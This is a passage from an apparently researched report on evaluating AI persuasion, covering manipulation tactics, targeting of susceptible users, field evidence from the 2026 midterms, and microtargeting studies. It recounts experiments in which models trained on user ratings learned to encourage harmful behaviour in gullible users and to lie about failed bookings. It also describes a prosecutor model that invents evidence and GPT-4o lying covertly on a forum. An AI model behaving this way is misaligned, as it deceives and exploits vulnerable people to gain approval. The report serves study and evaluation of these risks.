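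The limit of 100 contacts matters too. If the sender can write to all 1,000 people, the order of the messages makes no difference to the number of victims, which will be 50, or 60 with the better message. Selection helps most when contacts are scarce, for instance because each one takes a caller's time or risks a report to the police. It helps less when a model can talk to everyone at almost no cost.

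I also chose the improvement of one fifth arbitrarily.

 A message twice as good, sent at random, would win over ten people, one more than the imperfect selector.

Counting every victim equally, as the example does, probably understates the value of selection. Suppose a susceptible victim loses the equivalent of $200 and any other victim loses $100. The sender who picks at random causes an expected loss of $730, and the sender with the perfect list causes $4,600, more than six times as much. A tester who multiplied the five expected victims by the average potential loss of $110 would underestimate the random sender's harm at $550, because the people most likely to pay also lose the most.

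Two models can have the same average score but differ in the harm they could do. If 10% of people are susceptible, a model that persuades 5% of everybody scores the same as one that persuades 23% of susceptible people and 3% of the rest. But if each model messaged 100 people from a perfect list of susceptible people, the first would produce five victims and the second 23. A third model that persuades 6% of everybody would rank above both. If susceptible people were easier to persuade by the same ratio whichever model wrote to them, the ranking would still be correct and only the estimate of harm would be wrong. Average scores don't show whether that ratio is the same across models.

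### Varying the subject and the country

Among the tests described so far, Google DeepMind's experiments come closest to a contextual evaluation. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). The studies covered public policy, finance and health. In each subject, the researchers divided participants about equally among the information cards, the version of the model told to manipulate, and the version given only a covert goal and an instruction not to invent facts or deceive anyone.

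In the policy studies, the model argued for or against a national policy, and participants could then sign a petition or donate part of a bonus. In the finance studies, participants divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser or stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy. In the health studies, they chose between two supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects, and could ask for advice or trade some of their bonus for a trial supply. The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

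The researchers separated people who already leaned toward the model's position, and might come to hold it more strongly, from people who began on the other side and might switch. The results differed by subject.

| Subject | Beliefs | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions of the model strengthened and reversed more views than the cards did | Both won more petition signatures; donations did not differ significantly |
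| Finance | Both did better than the cards; the version told to manipulate strengthened the most views | Both led more people to stake their bonus; requests for advice did not differ significantly |
| Health | The version told to manipulate reversed the most views; the other strengthened fewer than the cards did | No significant differences |

A developer who tested only finance would have been much more worried than one who tested only health. Part of the difference in results may come from the cards the model was compared with, rather than from the model itself. The health cards presented reviews from supposed focus groups and were unusually persuasive, which left the model less room to do better. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions.

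Results differed by country on every measure in every subject. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference, whereas most comparisons between the UK and the US did not. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health, even though fewer of them strengthened their views. Because the researchers pooled the experimental conditions for these comparisons and adapted the materials to each country, some of the differences may reflect how readily people sign petitions or spend a bonus, regardless of who asks them. The differences are still a good reason not to assume that a score from UK participants applies in India.

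The same experiments tested whether counting manipulative tactics could replace measuring people's responses. Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight tactics in the policy conversations:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning other groups
- casting doubt on the person's surroundings
- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

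The two versions' rates, 30.3 and 8.8 percent, are the shares of their replies in which a language model found at least one of these tactics. The researchers had first checked the model's judgments against 5,401 human annotations.

The tactics had no consistent relationship with success. People were less likely to move toward the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These correlations are exploratory, and cause could run in either direction. For example, a model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting. But a tester who added up tactics would combine some that went with success and some that went with failure.

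In *Leading and Misleading*, Hayes and Meader (2026) compared AI and human authors who had the same prompt. The AI authors did better on every measure, but their lead was smaller for changes in attitude and behavior. Hayes and Meader concluded that message quality is not an effective measure of persuasion. That conclusion goes somewhat too far, since better messages still had some advantage, but the result is another reason not to treat a quality rating as the probability that someone will comply.

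Akbulut and colleagues note that they studied conversations with one person at a time, which leaves out the manipulation of groups or whole societies. They did not examine people using a model to write material for their own campaigns. They used only text, although King wrote that Google DeepMind planned to extend the work to audio, video, images and models that can take actions. They left highly personalized or subliminal techniques aimed at vulnerable people to future research, along with mental health, companionship and romance. Many of these are situations where one would expect *p* to be unusually high. In terms of the worked example, the researchers measured an average for each subject and country, but not the 23% and the 3% behind it.

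### When the model does the selecting

In the worked example, the sender chooses the recipients and sends them all the same message. A chatbot can also change the message depending on who is reading. Even a tester who cares only about the text then has to vary the person, because the worst text appears only in some conversations.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how a model could learn to do this without anyone intending it. Companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users and train on them. The researchers simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and rate its replies. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely.

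The researchers first assumed that every user would reward harmful behavior. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users liked the encouragement. The model also learned to claim that failed travel bookings had succeeded, since users couldn't see the error.

Most people talking to a chatbot about a serious problem would presumably not reward it for making the problem worse. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in the therapy conversations into two groups. Users whose background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot rewarded harmful encouragement, while users whose descriptions implied that they made their own decisions did not. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged harmful behavior almost exclusively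 with them. The result held when the descriptions no longer said that these users were gullible.

The researchers then ran two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. Models trained entirely on susceptible users often scored no worse than the original model. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training improved the models' test scores but barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy conversations.

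A random sample of users could miss the problem too. If 2 percent of users trigger the behavior, a tester who samples 100 users has about a 13 percent chance of finding none who do. A tester who finds two may dismiss them as oddities because the other 98 conversations look fine. Testers who deliberately played dependent users would find the problem much more efficiently.

Williams and colleagues had some success using another language model to judge replies to the situations used in training. It recognized open encouragement of harm in the therapy and political conversations but was less reliable with subtler behavior. When the researchers used such a judge to remove harmful examples from the booking assistant's training data, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings but started talking users out of traveling. Only the developer can run this kind of check, because outsiders don't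 have the training conversations.

The experiment has important limits. All the users were simulated, and their susceptibility was a lasting trait rather than a temporary state such as panic after a layoff. The models were small by today's standards, though the researchers found similar behavior in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to the 27-billion-parameter version. They argue that the simulated users don't have to resemble most people, because the model needs only a small minority to reward it for harmful replies. That is a reasonable defense of the claim that training on ratings can create this incentive, but it doesn't show how often commercial chatbots have learned to act on it.

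A model usually has little information about individual paid raters, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. A user's conversation reveals much more about that person, and a model that learns from the user's ratings can link those details to the responses the user rated highly.

A more recent experiment varied how hard the recipient was to persuade. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A larger Qwen model played a juror and reported its belief in conviction after each of three exchanges. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the prosecutor's reward depended only on how far that belief moved.

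With a juror who began at 10 percent, the prosecutor went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six. By the end of training, nearly every trial with that juror contained invented evidence, compared with 73 percent of trials with a juror who began at 50 percent. The trained models also invented more claims when they had to sell a house or give nutrition advice.

This experiment partly supports message scoring, because a tester could find the fabrications by comparing the prosecutor's words with the case file. But a developer who had trained and tested the model only with an undecided juror would have underestimated the problem. Wei and colleagues reduced it most by combining guidance on acceptable tactics with honest examples and penalties for misconduct.

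### Who the reader thinks is writing

The result may also depend on what people believe about their conversation partner. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes Tomaino's experiments with S. Jung, published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with an AI chatbot and others that they were talking with another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies, with instructions to argue against each person's initial view.

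Participants who believed they were talking with an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino proposes that people see little point in trying to change an AI's mind, so they raise fewer objections and become more open to what it says.

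The conversations were not identical, because the model responded to what each participant wrote, but the researchers changed only what they told participants. A tester who graded the model's replies without knowing what participants believed would have missed the cause of the difference. Tomaino's account gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so we can't use it to estimate how much a belief about the sender would change *p*.

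Other research is mixed on whether people respond differently to a message when they believe it comes from an AI. Stanford University (2025) described a study by Tormala and Lu in which people were more receptive to opposing messages when they believed an AI had written them. Participants considered AI better informed than a person, less biased and less intent on persuading them. But *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a model that argued against it. The researchers presented the model to some participants as an AI tool and to others as a human expert, and found no significant difference in how much it changed their beliefs. Tech Policy Press' *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* also found little evidence that ChatGPT was persuasive because people knew it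 was an AI.

Labels seem to make little difference either. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with one. The researchers could rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points, and almost all participants who saw the label remembered it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports the same for single written messages.

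These findings may be compatible. Many people will assume that an unlabeled chatbot is an AI, so they learn nothing new from a label, whereas Tomaino's comparison group believed they were talking to a person. Arguing with a human expert might also seem almost as pointless as arguing with a machine. And people have more to say against an opinion about exercise than against a detailed list of facts about a conspiracy theory. No experiment described here tests these explanations against one another, so the safest conclusion is that the sender's apparent identity matters in some conversations but not others.

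Knowing what the sender wants may matter more. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that a chatbot became less persuasive when it disclosed its intent to persuade. That fits Tormala and Lu's finding that people are receptive to AI partly because it seems to have no such intent. Testers should therefore at least record what volunteers believe about the model and its purpose. A volunteer who knows that an experiment is about persuasion may be more guarded than a customer who thinks a shopping assistant is neutral.

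### Whether context is the developer's responsibility

Critics of contextual evaluation can object that the operator that deploys the model is responsible for most of this. If a lender uses a chatbot to pursue people who are behind on their payments, the lender chose the audience, and a developer that tests its model on anxious debtors may be testing a decision it did not make and cannot reverse.

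The objection is right about cases where people outside the developer choose who receives the messages. A developer cannot know every mailing list its users will assemble, and retraining the model won't change which customers a lender chooses. Rules for operators, with penalties for breaking them, are better suited to governing those choices.

A developer can measure how much a model's effect differs between groups without knowing which group an operator will choose. Regulators often expect drug companies to study how a medicine works in patients with kidney disease, even though doctors decide who takes it. The doctors need that information to decide well, and the company is in the best position to collect it.

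The operator also doesn't control everything that happens in the conversation. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, no operator told the model to look for dependent users, but it learned to do so from their ratings. A person may also mention being lonely or out of work, and how the model responds to that is part of its behavior.

The two versions of the model that Akbulut and colleagues tested correspond to an operator who deliberately asks for manipulation and one who sets a goal that looks harmless, as a shop might when it tells its customer assistant to favor certain products. The 8.8 percent rate came from the second version, which the researchers had told not to deceive anyone. An operator acting in good faith could therefore deploy a model that sometimes appeals to fear or guilt, and would have little reason to suspect it. For chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the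 developer often runs the service itself, so it can't leave the problem to a separate deployer.

Developers can't test every audience, and each additional group requires more participants. They could start with a few states that are common among users and plausibly make people easier to exploit. Operators could then combine the results with what they know about their own customers. In the worked example, a lender that knows 30% of its customers are in the susceptible state could apply the 23% rate to them and the 3% rate to the rest, and predict that the message will persuade 9% of its customers overall. If the developer had published only the average, the lender would expect 5%.

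## The case that reach and trust limit harm more than persuasive skill

Everyone in the experiments described so far had agreed to take part, so they were already paying attention. Some researchers and commentators think laboratory tests therefore overstate the risk. Outside the laboratory, a model's messages compete with everything else people hear, and people may not notice or trust them.

Felix Simon (2026), who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, accepts the laboratory results in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, though he says he would have doubted them five years ago. But he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks it is difficult to get someone's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. He gave more detailed reasons in an earlier opinion piece, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*. People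 are generally skeptical of political messages, and each new message competes with many others. They also find reasons to dismiss information from sources they dislike, and Simon expects them to treat chatbots the same way. He is more worried that governments, parties and news organizations will erode public trust in themselves by using AI carelessly.

Simon relies mostly on general research on political persuasion and on the artificial conditions of the experiments. He also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Since a chatbot's replies cost very little, most of that money presumably goes to reaching voters. Saving a quarter to a half would be useful to a campaign, but it is modest for a technology that makes conversations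 almost free.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, starts from the same experiments and looks for their effects in public life. If any campaign or intelligence agency can use models that out-argue champion debaters, the effects should be visible. Tadepalli found no sign of them in the US midterm elections of November 2026, in foreign influence operations or on social media. Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Unlike the people a canvasser meets on the doorstep, participants volunteer for long conversations, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the model by default.

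The researchers who ran the study of 76,977 people partly agree. According to LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds*, they noted that models persuade best when people engage at length with arguments full of information, and that this may be the hardest condition to achieve in the real world.

### Evidence from the field

Tadepalli's largest figure is the $187 million or more that campaigns spent on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, about 90 percent of it by Republicans. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report of October 16 that Republican campaigns and allied groups had produced more than 80 percent of the ads. Republicans then lost heavily. In Texas, the Democrat James Talarico won a Senate seat despite being one of the candidates most often shown in deepfakes, or realistic fake recordings.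 Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertising.

However, we can learn little about chatbots from these advertisements. Campaigns used AI to show an opponent beside Hillary Clinton, for example, and viewers could not reply, whereas the models in the laboratory did best in long conversations full of facts. Coppock and colleagues found that the average campaign advertisement in 2016 had no detectable effect on voting intentions, so we would expect a disappointing result from advertisements of any kind.

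Tadepalli also argues that effective AI messaging would have produced a late swing that the polls partly missed, so Republicans would have beaten their polls. But the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This makes a large effect in the Republicans' favor unlikely but can't rule out a small one. If the advertisements gained Republicans half a point, the polls might have missed by four and a half without them. And if the advertisements had been changing minds for months, most of the change would have shown up in the polls before election day and not in the polling error.

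The evidence on text messages is more relevant because these campaigns used chatbots that hold conversations. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes bots that draw on campaign-approved material and can conduct thousands of conversations in a day. Tadepalli cites the response one campaign reported to CBS. Only 1.7 percent of the voters it targeted replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three of every 1,000 voters targeted.

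This is good evidence that attention was scarce, but it comes from a single campaign and doesn't show that the conversations failed to persuade. CBS published its article on October 30, before election day, and a reply rate can't show how the 17 voted. An hour is also a demanding standard, since the conversations in the largest laboratory study averaged nine minutes. The figure also doesn't show whether voters were avoiding AI or campaign texts in general. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found that some people in the texting industry expect AI to transform campaigning, while others consider political texts a limited and annoying tool that AI won't improve.

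For foreign influence operations, Tadepalli relies on reports OpenAI has published since 2024 about Russian, Chinese and Iranian groups using ChatGPT. None of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, a six-point measure of how far an operation spreads, and none gained a real audience. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the first report covers models that are now long out of date, and OpenAI can report only the operations it catches. An account that mostly replies to its own posts may be easier to catch than one with real readers.

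The same problem affects Tadepalli's social media example, a network of hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, which is plausible, but offers no measurement.

One field test suggests that a laboratory score can be too low. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organization Forethought, compares two tests of GPT-4o based on the forum r/ChangeMyView. When OpenAI's contractors graded its replies, GPT-4o ranked at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers from Zurich secretly posted its replies on the forum, its accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of real users at changing minds. GPT-4o lied freely in these replies, and in one case posed as a victim of rape. Linch considers the study unethical but also more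 realistic, because real manipulators will lie too.

The comparison is rough, because a contractor's grade and a changed mind are different outcomes. It also does not refute Simon's main point. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, so GPT-4o did not have to get their attention. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects than to the experiments, and rates current AI between an average person and an average professional persuader.

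### What a volunteer's attention hides

In the formula for harm in the previous section, *p* was the chance that a person complies. Outside the laboratory, it has two parts:

*p* = *a* × *q*

Here *a* is the chance that a person engages with the message, and *q* is the chance that someone who engages will comply. An experiment with paid volunteers keeps *a* close to 1, so it measures *q*. All 12 results that Hölbling and colleagues pooled came from participants recruited through Prolific, MTurk or Lucid, online services that supply people for paid studies. Pooling these results cannot show what would have happened to people who ignored the message.

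If only 17 voters in 1,000 reply, even a perfect persuader can't win over more than 17. If a chatbot moved every voter who replied by 9.4 points, the average in the laboratory study of 76,977 people, and didn't move anyone else, the average change across everyone it texted would be about 0.16 points. This figure is calculated rather than measured in the field. The real effect could be smaller if the people who reply are supporters with little room to move, or larger if they are undecided voters who are easier to persuade than the average volunteer.

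Persuasive skill still matters when engagement is low. A model that doubles *q* will persuade twice as many people whether 17 or 1,000 are listening. Simon and Tadepalli's position is better understood as a claim that engagement varies more than persuasive skill from one deployment to another, and they have a good case. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, AI moved opinions less than three times as far as ordinary participants did. Engagement can range from under 2 percent of strangers who receive a text to nearly everyone who opens a chatbot to ask it something.

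A volunteer also usually hears only one side. In an election, the opponent will answer and may use the same models, so the effects on the result could cancel out even if many individuals change their minds. A 2025 experiment in *Nature*, which Simon and Tadepalli both cite, came closer to this situation by having participants in the US, Canada and Poland talk with a model that supported a leading candidate during a national campaign. The conversations moved them further than political advertisements typically do, so months of competing messages did not prevent an immediate effect. But the researchers had arranged the conversations, and an immediate effect may not last until election day.

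Studies differ on how much of a persuasive effect lasts. Of the effects described earlier, roughly 40 percent remained after a month in the largest study, and about 15 percent remained after five to ten months in the experiments with debaters. The loss probably slows with time, since losing 60 percent every month would leave only about 1 percent after five months. Linch cites a much more lasting effect from an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent and the reduction persisted two months later.

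If 60 percent of the texting campaign's effect were lost between the conversation and the vote, the average effect would fall from 0.16 points to about 0.06.

### Does the argument carry over to fraud?

The argument works best for mass political opinion, because a campaign has to persuade many people, keep them persuaded until they vote and outdo an opponent. Fraud can be profitable with far fewer successes. Suppose a fraudulent message gets the same 1.7 percent reply rate, and one in 100 people who reply loses $500. Out of a million recipients, 17,000 would reply and 170 would lose a total of $85,000. That averages 8.5 cents per recipient, which would look trivial in a table of average effects, but the fraud would still be profitable if contacting and dealing with each recipient cost less than that.

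Decay does little to protect the victims, because the effect only has to last until they pay. Competition protects them less than it protects voters. A bank or a relative may warn them, but no rival campaign is trying to reach them. The people who reply may also be easier to deceive than the average volunteer, in which case laboratory studies would underestimate *q* even while they overestimated *a*.

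Trust remains an obstacle, since most people don't send money to strangers. The phishing experiments discussed later, under timing, are better evidence on this than surveys because the recipients weren't expecting a test. Simon's reasons also apply less directly to deceit, because he mainly discusses reasoned argument.

Scarce attention may even strengthen the case for contextual evaluation. In the town example, choosing whom to contact helped most when the sender could contact only a few people. If getting replies is what limits a sender, knowing who is likely to reply and when is more useful. A tester can measure that advantage only if people can ignore the message.

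### Assistants and companions

People open an assistant or companion app because they want to talk to it. The UK AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32 percent of chatbot users, equivalent to 13 percent of eligible voters, had used chatbots to research political issues. That is nearly eight times the share of targeted voters who replied to the American campaign's texts. The figures cover different countries and behavior, but the British voters sought out the chatbot without a campaign having to find them.

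The survey doesn't show that the chatbots changed anyone's vote. An assistant that explains two parties' tax policies may have no goal except to answer the question. The risk arises if a developer or operator gives it another goal, or if it learns one from users' ratings, as the models did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. In either case, the difficulty of getting people's attention would no longer limit the harm.

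Distrust of AI might limit harm. Simon points out that people in many countries already dislike the use of AI by governments, parties and the news media. But someone can distrust a party's chatbot and still trust the assistant that helped with their tax return. Tormala and Lu found that people are more receptive to opposing messages from an AI, which also suggests that distrust of institutions that use AI doesn't always extend to the AI itself.

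Decay matters less when someone talks to a companion every evening, because the companion can renew an effect before it fades. But the effects of repeated conversations may not accumulate. In the quiz experiment described earlier, Claude's influence weakened over repeated interactions, though a quiz partner is very different from a companion someone has confided in for months.

### How much the missing effects prove

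Tadepalli treats the lack of visible effects as evidence that AI persuasion isn't working, but critics can reply that hardly anyone could see such effects. AI companies and social media platforms hold the records of who read what. Outside researchers can study election results and public posts, but not private conversations with an assistant. The UK AI Security Institute notes that evidence about how people use chatbots politically, and with what effect, is "hard to come by".

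Small effects would be difficult to detect even with good access. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 30, a researcher would need nearly four million texted voters and as many untexted ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average shift of 0.06 points at the usual 5 percent significance level. Simon could still be right, because an effect that small would rarely decide an election. The lack of visible effects is good evidence against chatbots swinging national elections by several points, but much weaker evidence against harm concentrated in a few people, such as the 170 victims in a million, who would not affect any opinion poll.

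The 2026 campaign may also be a poor guide to later ones. Javaid (2026) writes in *Postmortem of AI ads* that the data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help them target future advertisements at very specific audiences. Linch doubts that AI persuasion has much effect today, but argues in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) that AI could soon be more persuasive than the best humans.

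### Observations that would decide between the views

A political campaign could measure *a* and *q* separately without texting millions of people. It would send everyone on a list the same opening message, then randomly assign each voter who replied to a chatbot conversation that either argued for the candidate or covered a neutral topic. It would later survey both groups on their opinions. If the chatbot worked as well as in the laboratory, about 320 completed surveys would be enough to detect the effect. At a reply rate of 1.7 percent, the campaign would need to send roughly 19,000 texts if everyone who replied completed the survey, and more if some didn't.

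If the voters who replied were persuaded about as much as paid volunteers, but very few replied, Simon would be right that attention is the main limit, and laboratory tests would still be measuring persuasive skill correctly. If those who replied were barely persuaded, the tests would be overstating skill as well. Repeating the trial with several models would show whether the models that score highest in the laboratory also persuade the most people per thousand texts. If they do, developers can use the scores to compare models even though the scores exaggerate the effect. If most of the effect came from voters in particular circumstances, there would be a stronger case for measuring who receives a message and when.

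For fraud, the useful measure is the money lost per thousand people contacted, which banks and telecommunications companies could estimate together. If this rate rose as models improved and the number of contacts stayed the same, persuasive skill would be a likely cause.

Only the companies that run assistants could do the equivalent test on them. A company that gives two groups of users different versions of a model could survey both groups a few months later on a subject the versions treat differently. If the groups' opinions had moved apart, the assistant would be influencing people who came to it on their own.

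## Does knowing the person make the message work better?

A sender who learns that someone has just lost a job can use that fact to decide whether to write to them (selection) or what to say (tailoring). Experiments on microtargeting, which means aiming political or commercial messages at narrow groups, mostly test tailoring. Researchers recruit the participants, then compare a message fitted to each person with one that isn't. So even if these experiments find that tailoring helps only a little, choosing whom to approach could still make a large difference.

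Even for tailoring alone, the results vary widely. In the UK AI Security Institute's study of 76,977 British adults, tailoring added less than half a point to an average shift of about nine points. In an experiment on phishing (fraudulent email that tries to obtain passwords or money), putting a friend's name on the message made it more than four times as successful.

### Advertisements matched to personality

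*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports on three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Advertisers could not choose an audience by personality, so the researchers used the pages people had "liked" as a proxy. In one campaign, a beauty retailer advertised to two groups of women, one whose likes suggested extraversion and one whose likes suggested introversion. Each group saw some advertisements written for extraverts and some for introverts.

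The odds of a purchase were 1.54 times as high when the advertisement matched the audience. Matched advertisements also did better in the other two campaigns, for a crossword app and a game. Matz and colleagues reported up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases. But the retailer's campaign reached about 3.1 million women and produced 390 purchases, or about one for every 8,000 women. If the matched and mismatched groups were the same size, matching gained the retailer about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women. That could be worthwhile for an advertiser who pays nothing extra to match, but it falls far short of controlling what people buy.

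Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in *Field Studies of Psychologically Targeted Ads Face Threats to Internal Validity* (2018) that Facebook does not assign viewers to ads at random. Its software predicts who is likely to respond to each ad and shows the ad to more of those people. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different people within it, so a difference in sales might come from the viewers rather than the wording.

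Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results. They have a point, because software that finds likely buyers would also help mismatched advertisements. It could produce the whole effect only if it found buyers more successfully for the matched ones. That is possible, and only Facebook has the records that would settle the question. If Eckles and colleagues are right, an experiment designed to measure the effect of tailoring partly measured Facebook's selection of who saw each advertisement.

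### Choosing among finished advertisements

Survey experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees what. In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) showed American participants a range of advertisements about a policy and used machine learning to estimate which ones worked best on which kinds of people. They then showed some new participants the advertisement their model predicted would persuade them most. Others saw either the advertisement that had performed best overall or one chosen without regard to performance.

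Targeting outperformed the alternatives by an average of 70 percent or more, but the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies tested. Matching people with advertisements on more than one characteristic brought no further gain. A second study used targeting to choose which policy to discuss with each person, and its advantage was more limited.

Comparing targeting with the single best advertisement is a demanding test, because any competent campaign that couldn't target would run that advertisement. The result is therefore good evidence that tailoring can help, and it suggests that a campaign may not need a detailed file on each voter. But a small effect is still small after a 70 percent improvement. If the best single advertisement moved opinion by two points, targeting would move it by about 3.4.

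Tappin and colleagues chose a message for every participant. A campaign that could afford to reach only a tenth of the electorate would also need to decide which voters to contact.

### Messages that a model writes for one reader

Language models can write a new message for each person instead of choosing from finished advertisements. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts (2024) tested this with 8,587 participants in *Evaluating the Persuasive Influence of Political Microtargeting with Large Language Models*. They put participants' answers about their demographics and politics into GPT-4's prompt and had it write a message on one of four political issues. The tailored messages raised support by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.226).

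Changing the number and type of personal details made no difference, and the generic messages did slightly better than the tailored ones. The reported *p*-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of tailoring from roughly 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better. The experiment was therefore precise enough to give fairly strong evidence against a large average benefit from this kind of information, at least with GPT-4.

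Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reached a conclusion more favorable to personalization in *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale*. In four studies with 1,788 participants, ChatGPT wrote product advertisements and political appeals for people with particular personality traits, political views or moral values. The personalized messages were significantly more influential than non-personalized ones, even when the prompt only named or briefly described the trait.

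In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) summarize the outcomes as people's ratings of how persuasive a message was, along with measures such as willingness to pay or donate. People may find a message persuasive without changing their minds, so these ratings are weaker evidence of persuasion than the shifts in support that Hackenburg and Margetts measured. The two teams also used different personal details, and knowing that someone values tradition may help a writer more than knowing that they are 52 and live in Ohio.

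*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, is the source of the most widely quoted figure. Its 900 participants each had a short online debate with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate. Those who debated GPT-4 with access to these details had 81.2 percent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than those who debated a person without access to them.

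The figure does not mean that GPT-4 persuaded 81.2 percent of people, or 81.2 percent more of them. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When GPT-4 and the human opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time. Dividing 64.4 by the remaining 35.6 gives about 1.81, or 81 percent above even odds. The same increase in odds can represent very different changes in the number of people who act:

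| Rate before | Rate after an 81.2% increase in odds | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.018% | 0.008 |
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.8 |
| 16% | 25.7% | 9.7 |
| 50% | 64.4% | 14.4 |
| 90% | 94.2% | 4.2 |

The shift in support that Hackenburg and Margetts reported is another kind of quantity. An average shift of five points on a 100-point scale could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. The figures of 81.2 percent and 4.83 points are not enough to tell which experiment found the larger effect.

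The figure of 81.2 percent also combines the effect of using GPT-4 with the effect of personalization, because it compares a personalized GPT-4 with an ordinary person. Without the personal details, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from the human debaters. This doesn't show that personalization made all the difference, because one comparison can be significant and another not even when the gap between them is modest. Isolating the effect of tailoring requires comparing GPT-4 with the details to GPT-4 without them.

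*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limitation. In a study of 400 people, the researchers matched advertisements to readers who scored high on openness or neuroticism. Participants chose the model's advertisements 51.1 percent of the time and human experts' 48.9 percent. This shows that a model can match experts at writing for a personality type. It does not show whether tailoring helped, because the model and the experts both tailored their advertisements.

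### When the sender gets the person wrong

Real senders often have outdated or mistaken information. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, deliberately included such mistakes. They ran two experiments, with 658 and 642 Americans, in which each participant saw six social media posts asking for donations to six cancer charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the other half. Participants could divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities.

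Each source supplied a generic post, a post fitted to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and a post written for someone with the opposite profile. For example, an older, conservative, religious man would see a post written for a young, liberal, non-religious woman. The researchers did not tell participants that any posts were personalized.

In the second experiment, participants gave on average 13.7 percent of their bonus to a correctly personalized post, 11.1 percent to a generic one and 11.0 percent to a wrongly personalized one. The advantage of correct over generic was statistically significant but came to only a quarter of a cent. In the first experiment, correct personalization had no significant advantage over generic posts. Caffier and colleagues suggest that the results differed because the human writers in the second experiment were writing for people like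 themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model's posts were the same in both experiments.

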